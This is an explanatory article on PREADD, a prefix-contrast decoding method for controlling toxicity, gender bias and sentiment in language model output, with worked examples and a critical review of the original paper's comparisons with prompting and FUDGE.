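# PREADD: Prefix-Adaptive Decoding for Controlled Text Generation

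## What PREADD is and the methods it set out to improve

PREADD (Prefix-Adaptive Decoding) steers what a language model writes, for example to make its output less toxic. For each token, roughly a word, it runs the model twice, once on the user's text alone and once with an extra sentence in front. It then uses the difference between the two predictions to steer the output towards or away from what that sentence describes. This requires no training and no changes to the model.

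Jonathan Pei, Kevin Yang and Dan Klein, all of the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the method in *PREADD*. They published the paper in July 2023 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a companion volume to the association's annual meeting, held that year in Toronto.

Klein was Yang's doctoral adviser, and the two had worked on the same problem before. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) steered a language model with a small, separately trained classifier, and Yang later applied related ideas to writing long stories. The dissertation that came out of this work, *Controlling Long-Form Large Language Model Outputs* (Yang, 2023), covers FUDGE and RLCD at length but gives PREADD less than a page. RLCD is a later method that fine-tunes a model on pairs of outputs from contrasting prompts. Yang calls PREADD a collaboration and "akin to a generalized version of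 prompting". It seems fair to consider PREADD Pei's project within a line of research that FUDGE began.

### How a language model picks its next token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Writing z(v) for the logit of token v:

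P(v | text so far) = exp(z(v)) / (sum of exp(z(u)) over all tokens u)

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Drawing from the whole vocabulary is called pure sampling. Many systems instead use top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens, because improbable tokens sometimes produce nonsense.

A token's log-probability equals its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at that step, so logits and log-probabilities are interchangeable for steering. Decoding-time control methods, including FUDGE and PREADD, adjust these numbers just before sampling each token, without changing the model's weights.

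Putting a prompt in front of the text also changes the next-token probabilities. Pei and colleagues illustrate this with the unfinished sentence "The manager is a complete". Without a prompt, the model gives a swear word a probability of 0.4, "newbie" 0.4, and "and" 0.1. With a sentence announcing toxic text in front, the swear word rises to 0.7, "newbie" drops to 0.1, and "and" stays at 0.1. The figures are only illustrative, but a prompt can be thought of as a list of shifts in log-probability, one for each token. Here the swear word moves by about +0.56 and "newbie" by about −1.39, while "and", which has nothing to do with toxicity, does not move.

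### Steering with a prompt

In early 2023, people could change a model's behaviour without retraining it by either writing a prompt or using an auxiliary model.

Prompting takes only one sentence and no data, and Pei and colleagues add that it may well improve as the underlying models do. However, the user can't scale a given prompt's effect on the probabilities. If the output is still too toxic, the user can reword the prompt or make it more emphatic, but can't predict how much the new wording will shift the probabilities.

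Avoiding something is harder still. The models in question were mostly base models, trained only to continue text and not to follow instructions, and they handled negation badly. Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* using nine standard datasets. For each, they took a working prompt, such as a request for the correct answer, and wrote a reversed version asking for the incorrect one. They ran 300 examples from each dataset through OPT and GPT-3 models of many sizes. Larger models did better on the ordinary prompts and worse on the reversed ones. The average of the two stayed near 50% at every size, about what one would expect if the models answered both prompts the same way. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, did only slightly better. These tests involve choosing an answer, and their prompts mostly replace "correct"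 with "incorrect" instead of adding "not", so they are only indirect evidence about toxic writing.

Pei and colleagues supply more direct evidence. Working with OPT-6.7B, an open base model with 6.7 billion parameters, they tried a negative prompting baseline: a sentence in front of the text declaring it free of the unwanted attribute. For gender bias the sentence was "The following text does not exhibit gender stereotypes." On toxicity and on gender bias alike, the output came out worse than with no added sentence at all. (They also cite Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, for the weakness of prompting. That citation carries little weight here, since the three techniques Welbl and colleagues compare are filtering the training data, filtering the output and steering with a classifier.)

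One guess about why such a sentence would backfire is that naming a thing brings it to mind, as with people told not to think of a white bear. Later work on other models partially supports this guess. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that a forbidden concept rebounds right after the instruction to avoid it, and more strongly when long or related text follows. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a milder pattern. A suppressed concept remains much easier to recover from the models' internal activations than one that never came up, but harder than one the prompt simply mentions.

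The most detailed account comes from *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), which tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small instruction-trained model, by telling it not to use a particular word and then asking questions to which that word was the natural answer. Across 40,000 samples, the model used the word anyway in 5% of cases where it had been unlikely to begin with, and in 44% of cases where it had been very likely. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures, but also in 13% of the successes. Priming therefore does happen, but more often the instruction fails because it lowers the word's probability too little.

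That is a problem of strength, and it fits the results in *UniDetox* (2025), where placing a safety instruction before the prompt helped only a little on OPT-6.7B, did not effectively detoxify the other models, and made the text noticeably less varied. The small benefit on OPT-6.7B doesn't quite match the outright harm that Pei and colleagues saw on the same model. Differences in wording may explain the discrepancy, which would be a reason not to rely on a single negative sentence.

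### Steering with a second model

FUDGE, whose name stands for Future Discriminators for Generation, takes the other option. Yang and Klein start from what they would like to have, namely the probability of the next token given that the finished text will have some attribute, such as formality. Bayes' rule rewrites this as

P(next token | text, attribute) = P(attribute | text plus next token) × P(next token | text) / P(attribute | text)

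The last term is the same for every candidate token, so it drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. What remains is

P(next token | text, attribute) ∝ P(attribute | text plus next token) × P(next token | text)

The language model already provides the second factor. A classifier has to provide the first. Suppose the text so far is "Do you", and the model gives "want" a probability of 0.3 and "prefer" 0.1. If the classifier puts the chance of a formal text at 0.2 after "want" and 0.9 after "prefer", the products are 0.06 and 0.09, and "prefer" is now the likelier word. (The numbers are invented for the example.)

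The classifier predicts from unfinished text whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. To train it, Yang and Klein cut each labelled text off after every token in turn and give each fragment the label of the whole text. A classifier trained this way can favour a token that doesn't meet the requirement itself but makes it likelier that later text will. In one of their poetry examples, the line had to end on a rhyme for "fear" at the tenth syllable. "Clear" could have followed the seventh syllable, but that was two syllables too soon. FUDGE generated "pretty" first, so "clear" fell on the tenth.

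Scoring every possible next token would be slow, since the classifier would have to evaluate a separate fragment for each one. FUDGE therefore scores only the 200 tokens that the language model ranks highest, so it can never choose a lower-ranked token, however well that token would serve the attribute. The limit appears to reduce success only slightly. When Yang and Klein tried 100, 200 and 400 candidates on a task that required staying on topic, their success measure was 0.54, 0.59 and 0.61.

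The method needs access only to the language model's output scores. It also needs labelled examples of the attribute and a classifier that uses the same tokenizer as the language model. A user can switch to a larger model from the same family and keep the classifier, but a model with a different tokenizer requires a new one.

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on three tasks, one of which was completing couplets. They took the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had each system write the second. A rule-based program counted a line as a success if it was in iambic pentameter, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a version of the same language model, GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned for the task, and 0% for the unmodified model. The fine-tuned model is the more useful comparison, because the unmodified model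 had no instruction to rhyme. Shakespeare's own lines scored 45%, which mostly shows how narrow the checker was. FUDGE's lines were less fluent than the unmodified model's, as measured by perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a language model. Perplexity was 71 for FUDGE and 44 for the unmodified model, and lower is usually considered better.

A classifier also lets users strengthen or weaken the control by multiplying its scores by a constant, which Yang and Klein call trivial. They don't do this in the couplet test because the result would no longer be the conditional probability that Bayes' rule gives. Their topic experiments do have an adjustable setting, which is roughly how many words from a topic list should appear. Raising it from 2 to 8 increased the average number of related topic words per output from 0.49 to 0.76, and perplexity from 39 to 57.

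*DExperts* (Liu et al., 2021) replaced the classifier with two small language models, an "expert" fine-tuned on text with the desired attribute and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on text with the unwanted one. At each step, DExperts subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiplies the difference by a strength α and adds the result to the base model's logits.

The burden of collecting training data depends a good deal on the attribute. For the couplets, Yang and Klein generated 10 million training samples with GPT-2 itself, and simple rules could supply the labels. Toxicity can't be labelled by such rules, so Liu and colleagues used about 160,000 comments that human annotators had marked as toxic and 1.4 million that they had not. Yet when they cut the training set to about 650 comments, about three minutes of fine-tuning on one GPU, DExperts still reduced toxicity to about the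 level of the best earlier method they had tested. The burden may therefore be lighter than it sounds if a labelled collection already exists. Otherwise, someone has to label data for each new attribute.

### What was missing

Neither option let the user adjust how strongly a prompt controls the output, though some earlier methods came close. *DExperts* includes a variant with no expert, which pushes the base model away from the toxic anti-expert. This variant reduced toxicity more than the earlier methods in the comparison, but it raised perplexity from 25 to 52 and still required a model fine-tuned on toxic comments. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021) avoided the extra model by comparing each token's probability with and without explicit encouragement of the unwanted behaviour. Pei and colleagues claim that PREADD is new in letting the user freely set the strength of control for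 any attribute a sentence can describe.

PREADD uses the base model itself as the anti-expert, adding a sentence, called the prefix, in front of the text instead of fine-tuning. It measures how the prefix shifts the next-token scores and multiplies those shifts by a control strength α. Setting α to 1 is the same as ordinary prompting, values above 1 exaggerate the prefix's effect, and negative values reverse it. Negative values also avoid the trouble base models have with negation. Instead of telling the model not to be toxic, the user writes a prefix that describes toxic text, and a negative α steers the output away from it.

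## How to generate text with PREADD, step by step

To run PREADD, a user needs a language model that reports its score for every possible next token, some text to continue, a prefix and a value for the control strength α. The procedure is:

1. Write a prefix stating that the text has the attribute. To make the output less toxic, write one that announces toxic text.
2. Run the model on the text alone and record the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary.
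3. Run the same model on the prefix followed by the text, and record the log-probabilities again.
4. For each token, subtract the plain log-probability from the one with the prefix. Call the result d.
5. Multiply d by α and add it to the plain log-probability.
6. Rescale the results into probabilities that sum to one, and draw a token.
7. Add that token to the end of both versions of the text, and go back to step 2.

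The prefix never appears in the output. The text may begin with an ordinary prompt, such as an instruction to write a film review. Both runs include this prompt, so α scales only the effect of the prefix.

In symbols, steps 4 and 5 are

d = log P(token | prefix, text) − log P(token | text)

new score = log P(token | text) + α × d

Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, which is the form Pei and colleagues give for the final probability:

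P(token) ∝ P(token | prefix, text)^α × P(token | text)^(1−α)

At α = 0 only the plain probability remains, and at α = 1 only the probability with the prefix. At α = −1 the formula squares the plain probability and divides the result by the probability with the prefix. At α = 2 it squares the probability with the prefix and divides the result by the plain one. In their main experiments, Pei and colleagues use −1 for toxicity and gender bias, which goes a full step past the plain model, and 2 for sentiment, which goes a full step past ordinary prompting.

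### How the model replaces a classifier

FUDGE gets its judgement of each token from a trained classifier. PREADD has none, but Bayes' rule shows that the two runs supply the same kind of information. The rule says

P(token | prefix, text) = P(token | text) × P(prefix | text, token) / P(prefix | text)

Dividing both sides by P(token | text) and taking logarithms gives

d = log P(prefix | text, token) − log P(prefix | text)

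The first term on the right is about the prefix, given the text and a candidate token: how probable is it that this sentence stood in front? An insult makes it more probable that a notice about toxic language came before, and a compliment makes it less so. So d measures how much a token raises the model's own probability of the prefix. The last term is the same for every token and drops out in the rescaling, which leaves

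P(token) ∝ P(token | text) × P(prefix | text, token)^α

With α at 1, this is FUDGE's formula with the prefix in place of the attribute. Comparing the two runs gives P(prefix | text, token) up to a constant, so the program doesn't have to calculate it directly. Each run also scores the whole vocabulary at once, so PREADD doesn't need to consider only the 200 most likely tokens, as FUDGE does. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same argument for a closely related method.

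The argument is loose because it treats the plain probability as an average over everything that might have come before the text, whereas the model computes it with nothing before the text. Bayes' rule also doesn't justify the result when α differs from 1. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) make this objection to setting the strength with an exponent in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, and give steering away from an attribute as an example.

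The rule fails there because PREADD at α = −1 divides each token's probability by the probability of the toxic prefix. That probability can be tiny, so there is no limit to how much PREADD can boost a token. Steering away by Bayes' rule would instead multiply each token's probability by the chance that the text is *not* toxic, which can never exceed 1.

Dekoninck and colleagues, who work at ETH Zurich, justify formulas like PREADD's in another way. They show that such a formula is the solution to an optimization problem stated in terms of KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For PREADD, the output distribution P is the one that minimizes

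(1 − α) × KL(P from plain) + α × KL(P from prefixed)

At α = −1 the weights are 2 and −1, so the output gets a double penalty for moving away from the plain model and a reward for moving away from the toxic one. This seems a better way to think about negative control, and it shows that the result is a compromise with no built-in guarantee that the text stays sensible.

### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens: an insult, "friend", "and", and a nonsense token that fits nowhere. The numbers in the first two columns below are invented, and the rest are calculated from them.

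| Token | Plain | With toxic prefix | d | α = −1 | α = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| insult | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.92 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| "friend" | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.10 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| "and" | 0.499 | 0.39999 | −0.22 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| nonsense | 0.001 | 0.00001 | −4.61 | 0.06 | 0.74 |

For the insult at α = −1, the calculation is 0.20² / 0.50 = 0.08. The same formula gives 0.90 for "friend", 0.62 for "and" and 0.10 for the nonsense token. The four values add up to 1.70, and dividing each by 1.70 gives the figures in the table.

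The insult's probability has fallen from one in five to one in twenty, as intended. But the nonsense token's probability has risen from one in a thousand to about one in seventeen, so it is now more likely than the insult. At α = −2, the nonsense token takes up three quarters of the total probability.

This happens because d depends only on the ratio of a token's probabilities in the two runs. The toxic prefix made the nonsense token a hundred times less likely, but the token was already almost impossible. No reader would notice the change, and it has nothing to do with toxicity. Yet it produces by far the largest d in the table, and a negative α turns it into a large boost. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Most are very improbable at any given point, and the model's estimates for those are rough, so some will have large ratios by chance.

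Pei and colleagues describe this as a rare failure of the method. In their experience, the text tends to become incoherent when α is above about 2.5 or below about -2.5. They saw this mostly when steering towards an attribute (positive control), where the reverse of the example happens: a token that is nearly impossible without the prefix gets a big boost if the prefix makes it slightly more likely. They attribute this to distributions that "spike" more and have higher entropy in positive control, but a spikier distribution normally has lower entropy, so it is unclear why the problem is more common there.

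The paper suggests discarding improbable tokens before applying the control, for example with top-k sampling or with nucleus (top-p) sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a total p, such as 0.95. Either method would remove the nonsense token from the plain column above. At α = −1, the probabilities are then 0.05 for the insult, 0.56 for "friend" and 0.39 for "and", so the insult is unlikely, as the user wanted.

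If a program applies the control before top-p at 0.95, it keeps "friend", "and" and the nonsense token and discards the insult, because the nonsense token is no longer improbable after the control. Anyone building PREADD from a library's standard parts should check which step comes first. Pei and colleagues used pure sampling in their main tests, so their results for PREADD don't include the protection that top-p gives when applied first.

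Some of those standard parts already exist. A demonstration notebook, *Stay On Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, runs a formula of the same form in Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used software library, through a setting called guidance_scale. The notebook also describes a negative prompt, which replaces the plain run and specifies what to steer the output away from. If the negative prompt is the text with the toxic prefix, a guidance scale of 1 − α is algebraically the same as PREADD, so α = −1 corresponds to a scale of 2.

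### Choosing the prefix

Pei and colleagues tried two kinds of prefix. PREADD-S uses a static prefix, which is the same handwritten sentence for every text in a task. For toxicity, it states that the following text "perpetuates negative stereotypes, is threatening or sexually explicit ...", which is also the paper's definition of toxic. For gender bias, it is "The following text exhibits gender stereotypes." For sentiment, it describes the text as having "a very positive sentiment and/or opinion", or a very negative one. *LaPA²* (2025), a later paper on controlling longer texts, calls these "hard" prefixes, meaning they consist of actual words rather than trained vectors.

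PREADD-D uses a dynamic prefix, which changes with the text. Pei and colleagues took RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of over 100,000 text openings with toxicity scores, and set aside the 1,000 most toxic sentences that were not in their test set. For each text to be continued, PREADD-D uses a small model that turns sentences into vectors to find the most similar of these 1,000 sentences, which becomes the prefix. The prefix is an example of toxic writing rather than a description of it, and a base model given a toxic sentence tends to continue with more toxic text.

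Neither the static nor the dynamic prefix was consistently better at reducing toxicity, which Google's Perspective API scored from 0 to 1. When OPT-6.7B continued the most toxic openings, average toxicity was 0.299 with the static prefix and 0.326 with the dynamic one. The dynamic prefix did better on randomly chosen openings (0.122 against 0.134) and on toxic openings with another base model, GPT-J-6B (0.240 against 0.269). Perplexity was higher with the dynamic prefix in all three cases.

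The paper's relevance score, which measures how similar the continuation is to the opening, fell only slightly further with the dynamic prefix than with the static one, even though PREADD-D subtracts the effect of a sentence on the same subject. But PREADD-D needs a bank of examples, which gives up part of the method's appeal, so a static sentence is easier to start with.

In both cases the prefix has to encourage the attribute, even when the aim is to remove it, because PREADD can only amplify or reverse a shift that the prefix causes. A prefix saying that the text is *not* toxic shifts OPT-6.7B toward toxic text, so amplifying that shift with a positive α would probably make the output more toxic.

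This suggests a quick check before using a new prefix: generate a few texts at α = 1 and see whether they clearly show the attribute. If they don't, a negative α will probably do little to reduce it. Pei and colleagues warn that results may depend on the prefix's exact wording and that finding a good one may take trial and error.

### Choosing α

The aim determines the sign of α, but the size is harder to choose. Pei and colleagues tried eight sizes on each of their tasks, using OPT-6.7B and the static prefixes. In the table below, α is negative for toxicity and gender bias and positive for sentiment. The row for 0 shows the results for the unmodified model.

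| Size of α | Toxicity | Perplexity (toxicity test) | Gender bias | Sentiment success | Perplexity (sentiment test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .375 | 62.9 | .201 | .168 | 51.3 |
| 0.5 | .329 | 61.0 | .179 | .226 | 52.5 |
| 1 | .299 | 69.1 | .157 | .412 | 56.0 |
| 1.5 | .272 | 74.0 | .149 | .543 | 64.7 |
| 2 | .274 | 83.3 | .150 | .631 | 68.4 |
| 2.5 | .253 | 82.3 | .153 | .612 | 73.1 |
| 3 | .236 | 96.6 | .158 | .466 | 88.3 |
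| 4 | .230 | 139.0 | .164 | .413 | 129.8 |
| 5 | .213 | 198.4 | .164 | .478 | 194.4 |

Toxicity, measured on the most toxic openings, keeps falling as the control gets stronger, but most of the useful reduction comes early. Going from 0 to −1 lowers toxicity by 0.076 and raises perplexity by about 6 points, while going from −1 to −5 lowers toxicity by a further 0.086 but almost triples perplexity. Some of that later reduction may come from garbled text, which may score as harmless just because it is unlikely to contain a recognizable insult.

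Gender bias is how far the probability that the next pronoun is female is from 0.5, averaged over sentences about 40 occupations. It is lowest at α = −1.5 and rises again as α becomes more negative. Overshooting seems a likelier cause of this rise than the one Pei and colleagues suspect, which is that strong control corrupts the model's output. For mechanics, the probability of a female pronoun was 0.276 in the unmodified model and 0.514 at α = −1, which is almost even. Another step of the same size in log-odds would take it to about 0.75, roughly as far from even as before but in the other direction. A single α can't suit every occupation, since the prefix shifts some of them much more than others.

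Sentiment success is the share of continuations that a classifier judges to have turned a positive film review negative. It peaks at α = 2 and drops by a quarter at 3. The partial recovery at 5 probably means little, because perplexity is almost 200 by then and a classifier that must label gibberish positive or negative could easily label about half of it negative.

At α = 1, PREADD is by definition the same as ordinary prompting, so the success rate of .412 in this column should be close to the .307 from the paper's separate test of ordinary prompting, which used the same prefix and the same kind of reviews. With 1,000 reviews, the gap is too large to be due to chance, and Pei and colleagues don't explain it. If .412 is correct, doubling the prefix's effect adds about 22 percentage points to what a prompt achieves, rather than the 32 implied by the separate test.

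Pei and colleagues say they chose their settings partly on results and partly on principle, since −1 is the direct opposite of the prefix. For toxicity and gender bias, −1 isn't the best value in the table, so they can't have chosen it to make the method look better. For sentiment, 2 is the best value, and the scores in the table include the one they report as their main result. That makes the result slightly optimistic, though success was almost as high, at .624, on the reverse task of turning negative reviews positive. For a new attribute, −1 or 2 is a sensible first try, along with a few values on either side, tested on separate examples.

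Strengths in other papers may be on a different scale. Dekoninck and colleagues write PREADD as the plain model plus λ times the prefixed one, divided by 1 + λ so the weights add up to one. In PREADD's notation, α = λ / (1 + λ). Their toxicity setting of λ = −0.6 is therefore equivalent to α = −1.5, which is stronger than α = −1.

### What it costs to run

PREADD needs the model's scores at every step. This isn't a problem with an open model run on one's own hardware, but it can be with a model behind an API. Pei and colleagues say only that PREADD could technically run through OpenAI's GPT-3 API, though less efficiently.

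The larger drawback is that PREADD runs the model twice for every token. Dekoninck and colleagues timed a comparable formula with two prompts on Llama-2-13b-Chat, a 13-billion-parameter model, using a single Nvidia H100 GPU. A single run of the model took 24.9 milliseconds per token, the two-prompt formula took 48.4, and formulas that combined four prompts took 97.

They reduced the two-prompt time to 30.4 milliseconds with speculative sampling. In this method, a faster part of the computation drafts several tokens, and the full formula then checks them all in one pass, replacing some in a way that leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Here the model with one prompt drafted the tokens, and the second prompt was used only for the check. A simple autocompletion program also helped. It cut the single-prompt time to 22.8 milliseconds, so the fairer comparison is 22.8 against 30.4, or about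 a third more time for the second prompt.

PREADD would probably save less than that. The check rejects more drafted tokens the further the steered probabilities are from the plain ones, and the timed formula steers gently, equivalent to α = 1/3. When Dekoninck and colleagues varied the strength, stronger steering took more model runs per token, and their strongest setting was only α = 1/2. In the four-token example, if the plain model drafts, about 91% of its tokens would pass the check at α = 1/3, but only 71% at α = −1.

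## How PREADD scored against prompting and FUDGE in its authors' tests

Pei and colleagues tested PREADD on toxicity, gender bias and sentiment, mostly with OPT-6.7B as the base model. In each test they also ran the unmodified model, a prompt, and FUDGE, which reweights the next token with a trained classifier. For toxicity and gender bias, the prompt was a sentence saying that the text lacks the attribute. For sentiment, it was the same sentence that PREADD used as its prefix. These are their main results, from 2023:

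| Test | Base model | Prompt | FUDGE | PREADD-S | PREADD-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, most toxic openings | .375 | .441 | .355 | .299 | .326 |
| Toxicity, random openings | .152 | .200 | .128 | .134 | .122 |
| Gender bias | .201 | .254 | .201 | .157 | – |
| Sentiment, positive to negative | .168 | .307 | .532 | .631 | – |
| Sentiment, negative to positive | .141 | .365 | .551 | .624 | – |

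Lower scores are better for toxicity and gender bias, and higher scores are better for sentiment. Pei and colleagues report in their abstract that PREADD beat both prompting and FUDGE by "12% or more" on the main measure for each task. PREADD-S, the version with a fixed handwritten prefix, did so in every row except random openings, where FUDGE did slightly better.

### Toxicity

The openings come from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a dataset for measuring how readily language models produce toxic text. Its creators took 25,000 sentences of web text from each of four bands of toxicity score and split each one into an opening and a continuation. Pei and colleagues used 1,000 random openings and the 1,000 most toxic ones. Each method generated 32 tokens after each opening, and Google's Perspective API scored the generated text.

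On the most toxic openings, PREADD-S reduced average toxicity by 20% compared with the base model and FUDGE reduced it by 5%, while the negative prompt increased it by 18%. The difference between PREADD-S and FUDGE is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.000002).

On random openings, neither PREADD-S nor PREADD-D, which uses a toxic example sentence as its prefix, differs significantly from FUDGE (p = 0.38 and 0.46). The evidence that PREADD beats FUDGE on toxicity therefore comes from openings that are already very hostile. The base model's toxicity score on random openings was only 0.152, which leaves less room for any method to outperform the others.

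These scores cover only the continuation. When Pei and colleagues scored the opening and continuation together on the toxic set, PREADD-S lowered the average toxicity score only from 0.757 to 0.742. The passage as a whole would still read as toxic, and PREADD does nothing to steer the continuation toward criticizing the opening.

### Human ratings

Pei and colleagues also paid workers on the Surge AI platform to judge 400 continuations from the base model and 400 from PREADD-S, all written after the most toxic openings. The workers marked each one as toxic or not, fluent or not, and on topic or not.

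| Share judged | Base model | PREADD-S |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| Fluent | 61.5% | 56.5% |
| On topic | 55.5% | 60.0% |

The drop in toxicity, as judged by workers, is statistically significant and, at about 22%, close to the drop in the Perspective scores. This is probably the best evidence that PREADD works, because it doesn't depend on an automatic scorer. Workers still judged more than four in ten of PREADD's continuations toxic.

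The differences in fluency and relevance aren't statistically significant. Pei and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but 400 ratings per method are too few to support that conclusion. The margin of error on the fluency difference is about 7 percentage points, so the real loss could be anywhere from zero to 12 points.

An earlier, smaller experiment was less favourable to PREADD. Workers compared 100 pairs of continuations, one from PREADD and one from the base model, and could choose either or neither as better. They preferred PREADD on toxicity by 43 to 30, but the base model on fluency by 41 to 32 and on relevance by 42 to 31. Pei and colleagues dropped this design after inspecting the answers. Often one continuation was much less toxic and only slightly less fluent, so workers rated the other one higher on fluency, even though they might have called the less toxic one fluent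 if they had seen it alone.

Their reason is sound if the question is whether PREADD's text is acceptable. But side-by-side comparison is good at detecting small losses, and the perplexity scores also suggest a small loss in fluency (69.1 for PREADD-S and 62.9 for the base model). With so few pairs, none of the three preferences is large enough to be statistically clear. The workers did not compare PREADD with FUDGE in either experiment.

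### Sentiment

For this task, Pei and colleagues took the first 32 tokens from each of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative film reviews in the Stanford IMDb dataset. Each method then generated 64 more tokens, which were supposed to have the opposite sentiment. To check whether they did, the researchers used a BERT classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on other IMDb reviews. It was about 96% accurate on held-out reviews, but those were written by people, and it may be less accurate on machine-written fragments.

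PREADD turned positive reviews negative 63.1% of the time and negative reviews positive 62.4% of the time, compared with 53.2% and 55.1% for FUDGE. PREADD's text was harder to predict than the base model's, with a perplexity of 68.4 against 51.3 on the positive reviews, and less similar to the opening. Some loss of similarity is expected when the continuation reverses the opening's sentiment.

The paper gives two results for ordinary prompting, 41.2% and 30.7%, and does not explain the difference. That 10.5-point gap is larger than PREADD's 9.9-point lead over FUDGE on the same reviews, so these figures are hard to rely on in detail.

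The significance tests are also inconsistent with the reported success rates. For PREADD against the prompt, Pei and colleagues report p = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. With 1,000 paired yes-or-no outcomes and success rates of 63.1% and 30.7%, a paired t-test would give a value below 10⁻²⁵ no matter how the successes overlapped. They may have run the test on fewer reviews, or on the classifier's raw scores. PREADD's advantage over a plain prompt is large enough to hold despite these discrepancies, but its lead over FUDGE is less certain.

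### Gender bias

WinoBias is a set of 3,160 sentences, each mentioning two of 40 occupations and then using a pronoun for one of them. Pei and colleagues kept the sentences in which the pronoun could refer to only one person, which gave them 792 for testing and another 792 for training FUDGE's classifier. They cut each sentence off just before the pronoun and measured how likely the model was to continue with a female pronoun rather than a male one. Bias, as before, is the average distance of that probability from 0.5.

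PREADD lowered it from 0.201 to 0.157. FUDGE left it at 0.201, and the negative prompt raised it to 0.254.

The average distance from 0.5 can fall for different reasons, however. A method might weaken stereotypes in both directions, making "she" less likely for nurses and more likely for mechanics. Or it might make "she" more likely for every occupation, which would still lower the average distance because the base model leans male for 30 of the 40 occupations. The paper lists the probabilities for each occupation, and the calculations below use them to check which happened.

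PREADD raised the probability of a female pronoun for 33 occupations, lowered it for 6 and left 1 unchanged. Of the 10 occupations that already had a probability above 0.5, 8 moved further from 0.5, including supervisors (from 0.559 to 0.682) and hairdressers (from 0.699 to 0.750). Only cashiers moved closer, from 0.518 to 0.500.

A crude alternative does equally well on the paper's measure. Suppose the odds of a female pronoun (its probability divided by that of a male one) were multiplied by 1.8 for every occupation, with no regard to stereotypes at all:

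| | Base model | PREADD-S | All odds × 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, all 40 occupations | .201 | .157 | .156 |
| Bias, 30 that leaned male | .220 | .151 | .122 |
| Bias, 10 that leaned female | .143 | .173 | .258 |
| Average probability of a female pronoun | .370 | .442 | .493 |

A blanket push towards "she" would therefore give the same average bias as PREADD. The other rows show that PREADD reached it with a smaller overall shift and did much less damage where the model already leaned female. PREADD moved farmers from 0.205 to 0.435 but nurses only from 0.805 to 0.808, while a blanket push would have taken nurses to 0.881.

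The negative prompt made a female pronoun less likely for 35 of the 40 occupations. PREADD's prefix says the opposite but must have had much the same effect, since PREADD at α = −1 reverses whatever its prefix does. It seems that any mention of gender stereotypes makes OPT-6.7B more likely to choose "he", especially for manual jobs, and that PREADD reverses this effect. This corrects a good part of the model's male default, but it doesn't reduce stereotypes about jobs associated with women. Anyone who needs that would need to check those jobs separately rather than rely on the average.

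### The same tests on a second model

Pei and colleagues repeated some of their tests on GPT-J-6B, another open base model of similar size. They used only the most toxic openings and only the positive reviews, and reported no p-values.

| Test | Base model | Prompt | FUDGE | PREADD-S | PREADD-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | .301 | .332 | .293 | .269 | .240 |
| Gender bias | .252 | .219 | .255 | .146 | – |
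| Sentiment | .194 | .331 | .495 | .583 | – |

PREADD again comes first in every row, so its success isn't specific to OPT-6.7B. PREADD-S beats FUDGE on toxicity by a smaller margin here, 8%. The negative prompt made toxicity worse, as before, but it reduced gender bias, so telling a base model to avoid something doesn't always backfire. It is worth trying first because it takes almost no effort.

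### Was the comparison with FUDGE fair?

FUDGE used top-k sampling, choosing each token from the 100 most probable, while PREADD, prompting and the base model sampled from the whole vocabulary. Pei and colleagues say that FUDGE needs this cut-off, but they could have applied it to the other methods too. Yang and Klein did this in their poetry and topic tests in 2021, where every system sampled from the 10 most probable tokens.

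This makes the perplexity scores useless for comparing FUDGE with PREADD. FUDGE's perplexity on the most toxic openings was 26.6, less than half of the unmodified model's 62.9. Steering doesn't normally make text that much more predictable, so most of the difference must come from discarding improbable tokens. Pei and colleagues flag the problem in their tables but don't discuss whether it also affected the toxicity and sentiment scores. It could have shifted them in either direction. Top-k sampling removes stray words that might confuse a sentiment classifier, but it also favors the most predictable continuation, which may well be more abuse when the opening is abusive.

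Pei and colleagues also tried eight values of α, PREADD's control strength, on the test prompts themselves. They report no such search for FUDGE, only one for its classifier's learning rate, even though Yang and Klein had called adjusting the strength trivial. This difference matters more for sentiment than for toxicity. On the most toxic openings, PREADD did better than FUDGE even at α = −0.5, the weakest setting tried (0.329 against 0.355), so a lucky choice of α can't explain that result. On sentiment, PREADD at α = 1.5 succeeded 54.3% of the time, hardly more than FUDGE's 53.2%. Its lead there comes from the stronger setting of 2, and FUDGE might have caught up if its strength had also been increased.

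FUDGE's classifier was OPT-125M, which has about a fiftieth of the base model's parameters. FUDGE is meant to work with a small classifier, and Yang and Klein had used even simpler networks. For toxicity, the classifier also had plenty of training data, since it could use all the labels in RealToxicityPrompts except those for the test prompts. Those labels came from Perspective, which also scored the results, so if anything they should have helped FUDGE.

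In the gender bias test, however, FUDGE changed the probability of a female pronoun by at most 0.004 for any occupation after training on 792 examples. Pei and colleagues suspect that the classifier couldn't learn such a subtle attribute from so little data, which seems right. The result illustrates an advantage of PREADD, which needs no training examples, but it doesn't show how PREADD would compare with FUDGE if the classifier had learned the task.

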